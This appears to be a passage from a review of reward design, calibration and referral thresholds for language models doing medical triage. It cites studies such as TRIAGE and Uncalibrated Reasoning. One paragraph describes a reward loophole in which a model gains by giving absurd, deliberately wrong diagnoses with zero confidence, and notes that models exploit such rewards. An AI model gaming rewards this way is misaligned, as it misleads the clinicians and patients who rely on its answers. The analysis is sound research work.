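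Medical researchers have tried similar rewards. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a betting game in which a confident answer earns a large reward if it is right and a large penalty if it is wrong. *CARE* rewards confidence in right answers about medical images and penalizes it in wrong ones. It measures confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer.

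These rewards do little to help the headache patients from earlier, 70% of whom have migraine and 3% a brain bleed. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, an answer with a probability p of being right earns p² on average if the model's stated confidence is also p. "Migraine, 70% sure" earns 0.49 and "brain bleed, 3% sure" earns 0.0009. The first answer is perfectly calibrated, but a clinic can't tell from it whether the other 30% is a tension headache or a brain bleed.

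Letting the model choose which answer to be confident about also creates a loophole. Suppose the reward is 1 point for a right answer minus the log loss. A diagnosis that is 50% likely to be right, stated with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. An absurd diagnosis stated with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model scores higher by being wrong on purpose. Damani and colleagues avoid this by using the Brier score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that models exploit some combined rewards on practical datasets. Asking the model the same question about every patient, such as "What is the probability of an emergency?", closes the loophole.

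Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, used fixed questions of this kind. The model read a hospital patient's notes up to some point in the stay and predicted, for example, whether the patient would later need a ventilator. The reward was the log score. On 500 test questions, training reduced the calibration error from 0.127 to 0.040 and raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.70 to 0.80. Before training, the model's Brier score was no better than that from giving every patient the average risk. But the events happened in about a quarter of cases, so the results give little evidence about risks of 1% or 2%. The results also depend on another language model, which wrote the questions and read the answers from the later notes.

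### TRIAGE

In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the records of intensive-care patients, whose measurements come at irregular times. The model estimated the risk of death in hospital in four datasets and of sepsis within six hours in the fifth. Despite its name, the system doesn't decide who should go to hospital.

The researchers first found that reasoning can make a model's probabilities too extreme for a threshold to be useful. When gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, reasoned about 3,228 patients before answering whether they would die, its confidence in its answers never fell below 99.98%, so nearly every patient's predicted risk was 0% or 100%. In 72% of cases the reasoning ended with a verdict, which made the answer that followed almost certain.

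Jang and colleagues' model instead writes down the evidence for death and for survival separately, then gives a one-word answer without stating a verdict first. The risk estimate is the probability the model assigns to the answer "death". The researchers first trained the model on examples in this format with supervised learning, then used a form of GRPO and compared two rewards.

The per-patient reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which is a proper score. The batch-level reward compares patients' log-odds of death. For a patient who died, the log-odds should be at least 1 higher than the average estimate for each survivor in the batch. Suppose the model gives this patient a 27% chance of death (log-odds of −1) and gives two survivors 5% and 18% (−3 and −1.5). The first gap is 2, which is enough, but the second is 0.5, which falls short by 0.5. The reward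 is minus the average squared shortfall, −(0 + 0.25)/2, or about −0.13.

| Training, one dataset | Calibration error | Brier score | Area under precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.246 | 0.167 | 59.6% |
| Then per-patient reward | 0.087 | 0.047 | 62.5% |
| Then batch-level reward | 0.079 | 0.037 | 64.4% |

The last column measures how well the model ranks patients when the outcome is rare. The batch-level reward did slightly better on all three measures, but its 1.9-point lead in ranking is smaller than the standard deviation between splits of this dataset (3.4 points in the main experiment). Across all five datasets, reinforcement learning with the batch-level reward cut the average calibration error from 0.180 to 0.038 and raised the ranking measure from 55.3% to 57.4%, compared with 55.5% for the best conventional model, which gives no explanation.

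The batch-level reward can't have produced the calibration by itself. It depends only on differences between patients, so multiplying everyone's odds of death by ten would leave it unchanged. The training also included a log-score term for the final answer, which penalizes such a shift.

The mix of patients probably explains part of the gain too. In the supervised stage, half the cases in each batch had the bad outcome, compared with 4–18% of real patients. A model trained on that mix would give a patient with an uninformative record a 50% risk, when the true figure in the dataset above is about 14%. The reinforcement learning stage used the natural mix. Correcting the supervised model's odds, as described above for a new clinic, might have removed much of the error without reinforcement learning, but Jang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

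### How GRPO distorts probabilities

Jang and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division can lead a model to state the wrong probability even under a proper scoring rule, for the same reason that it can cancel a larger penalty for missed emergencies.

Suppose the model states a risk of about 5% for patients whose true risk is 5%. Under the log score, a small increase in the estimate improves the score for an emergency 19 times as much as it worsens the score for a non-emergency. There are also 19 non-emergencies for every emergency, so the effects cancel and the estimate stays at 5%. The division makes each case's effect about the same size, so the 19 non-emergencies outweigh the one emergency and the stated risk falls.

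Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this effect in a simulation with 20 categories of question and estimates limited to 1–99%. With the division, the model stated 1% for every category with a true probability below one half and 99% for those above it. Without the division, its estimates were almost exactly right. When they trained a language model to predict the results of gene experiments, the calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. In triage, the same distortion would give patients with risks of 5% and 40% the same estimate of 1%, so no threshold could separate them. *AlphaBet* adds a proof that the distortion can also flatten the probabilities or move them between outcomes, depending on how much the scores vary for each outcome.

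### Fitting a threshold on local cases

A clinic that can't retrain a badly calibrated model can instead adjust the referral threshold, using a method Yamin and colleagues describe. Clinicians review a sample of local cases and decide which were emergencies, and the model gives a probability for each case. The clinic chooses a cost ratio, which sets the penalty for a missed emergency relative to a needless referral. A program then tries every possible threshold and keeps the one with the lowest total penalty. Yamin and colleagues also inferred models' default cost ratios and changed them by prompting.

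In this invented example, the model underestimates the risk of many patients:

| Stated risk | Patients | Emergencies | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 6 | 1% |
| 3% | 300 | 27 | 9% |
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 30% |

With a ratio of 20, the usual formula gives a threshold of 1/21, or about 4.8%. The clinic would refer only the last group, missing 33 emergencies and making 70 needless referrals, for a total penalty of 33 × 20 + 70 = 730. With a cutoff of 2%, it would also refer the middle group, missing 6 emergencies and making 343 needless referrals, for a total penalty of 463. Referring everyone would result in a penalty of 937.

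The clinic can apply the 2% cutoff outside the model or put the equivalent ratio in the prompt. A 2% cutoff corresponds to a ratio of 49, so the clinic would give this model a ratio of 49 to get the decisions it wants for its own ratio of 20. The method works even when the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, because it uses them only to rank patients. That suits most of the models Yamin and colleagues tested, whose rankings were more reliable than their probabilities.

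Setting the threshold afterwards can't repair a wrong ranking. If a model gives patients with aortic dissection lower probabilities than patients with heartburn, any cutoff that refers the dissection patients also refers the heartburn patients. Ties cause a similar problem, because no cutoff can separate patients with the same probability. When Jang and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b write down a risk without reasoning first, 37% of patients got the same number, and seven numbers covered three-quarters of patients.

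A cutoff chosen from too few emergencies is unreliable. If 2% of patients have an emergency, 500 reviewed cases contain about ten. If a missed emergency counts 100 times as much as a needless referral, catching one more emergency justifies up to 99 extra needless referrals, so a single unusual patient in the sample could change the advice for a fifth of the clinic's patients. A condition that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing in the sample. Yamin and colleagues' main analysis included only four emergency vignettes, and they chose and scored the cutoffs on the same cases.

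The cutoff can also go out of date. Patients who write at night may be sicker than those the clinicians reviewed, and an updated model may output different probabilities for the same patients. Yamin and colleagues therefore say that the relation between stated and actual risk must stay stable, or the clinic must re-estimate it periodically.

### Thresholds compared with safety-weighted rewards

For a single decision based on a complete record, training a model to give probabilities and setting the threshold afterwards seems better. Anyone can see the ratio used to set the threshold, change it without retraining, and check the probabilities against patient outcomes. But the evidence is limited. In the closest comparison, Barata and colleagues' skin cancer study, thresholds matched or beat a reward table for simple choices but did worse in the most complicated test, where the reward-trained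 model also had more information.

Moving the referral threshold after training changes which probabilities lead to a referral, but it adds no medical knowledge to the model. If the model assigns a probability of only 0.5% to a patient who has a dissection, the clinic would have to refer almost everyone to catch that patient. Training with a proper scoring rule or a penalty for missed emergencies can help the model detect signs of dissection, but only if the training cases include dissections.

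Unasked questions are a more serious problem, because a model can be perfectly calibrated without asking anything. For the headache patients, 3% is a calibrated answer if the model hasn't asked whether the pain came on within seconds. Asking lowers the average Brier score only from 0.029 to 0.025, so even a tiny penalty per question would train the model to skip it. Yet at a cost ratio of 100, the question is well worth asking. A model that interviews patients therefore needs an approximate threshold during training to learn which questions to ask.

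Free-text advice has no single probability to compare with a threshold, because a chatbot may give several instructions at once, such as to check blood sugar, call a doctor today and go to hospital if vomiting starts. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) partly addresses this for X-ray reports by training a model to attach a confidence score to the whole report or to each sentence, so that doctors know what to check. But a warning that the model left out gets no score. A developer could ask the model separately for the probability of an emergency and have a program use it to choose the main recommendation, but would still need to check that the rest of the text doesn't contradict that recommendation. For questions and warnings, penalties like those in Liévin and colleagues' simulated consultations still seem necessary.

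### Handing the case to a clinician

A chatbot can also take a third action, passing an uncertain case to a clinician, with its own penalty that includes the clinician's time. Suppose the penalty is 50 for a missed emergency, 1 for a needless hospital referral and 0.2 for a call from a nurse, who is always right. For a patient with probability p of an emergency, the average penalty is 50p for advising rest, 1 − p for referring to hospital and 0.2 for arranging the call. Advising rest has the lowest average penalty when p is below 0.4%, referring to hospital when p is above 80%, and arranging the call in between.

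If the nurse misses one emergency in ten, the average loss from a call rises to 0.2 + 5p. The lower risk limit for choosing a call barely changes, but the upper limit falls from 80% to about 13%. Patients above that risk should go straight to hospital, because a call could wrongly reassure them.

Many systems instead hand over cases when they are unsure of the answer. *ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026) used language models to judge from written descriptions whether lung nodules were malignant. It passes a case to a specialized image model if the calibrated probability is close to 50%, and it settled 76.5% of cases without doing so. Unless the band around 50% is very wide, a nodule with a 10% risk of cancer counts as a confident "benign". If missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the cases most in need of a second opinion would include those with a risk near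 2%.

Rewards can contain the same assumption. *TIAR* analyzes a common rule that gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Under this rule, a model should decline only when it is less than 50% likely to be right. A chatbot that gives migraine a 70% probability would therefore answer "migraine", however dangerous the other possible diagnoses are.

Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, tested handovers using real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. The AI alone got 92.0% of findings right, and the radiologists alone got 91.9%. A system that chose between them also got 92.0%. When the system could also choose a radiologist who could see the AI's opinion, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist.

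The best version could make this choice from the finding in question alone, without the image, so it had apparently learned which reader to trust for each finding rather than which patients were hard to judge. The researchers also pooled the radiologists' readings and counted all errors equally, so the result doesn't show whether the system missed fewer dangerous findings.

Language models seem to answer too readily. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that even accurate models often answer medical questions when they should decline, and that offering "I don't know" as an explicit option helped more than using a larger model. In a test by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, a model left the urgency level open in 4 of 60 cases, while a clinician did so in 6 of a sample of 16. In one of those six, the clinician thought it was too early to tell, although the model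 had chosen the reference level. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), models and three clinicians followed simulated consultations and could choose an urgency level at any stage. The clinicians tended to wait longer and agreed almost perfectly with the reference levels. The best model's agreement was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

Waiting can be harmful. If a nurse takes three hours to call back, a patient with a stroke may lose the chance of effective treatment. A delay that does a tenth as much harm as a missed emergency has the same effect on the calculation as a nurse missing one emergency in ten. When callbacks are slow, the chatbot should therefore send more patients straight to hospital.
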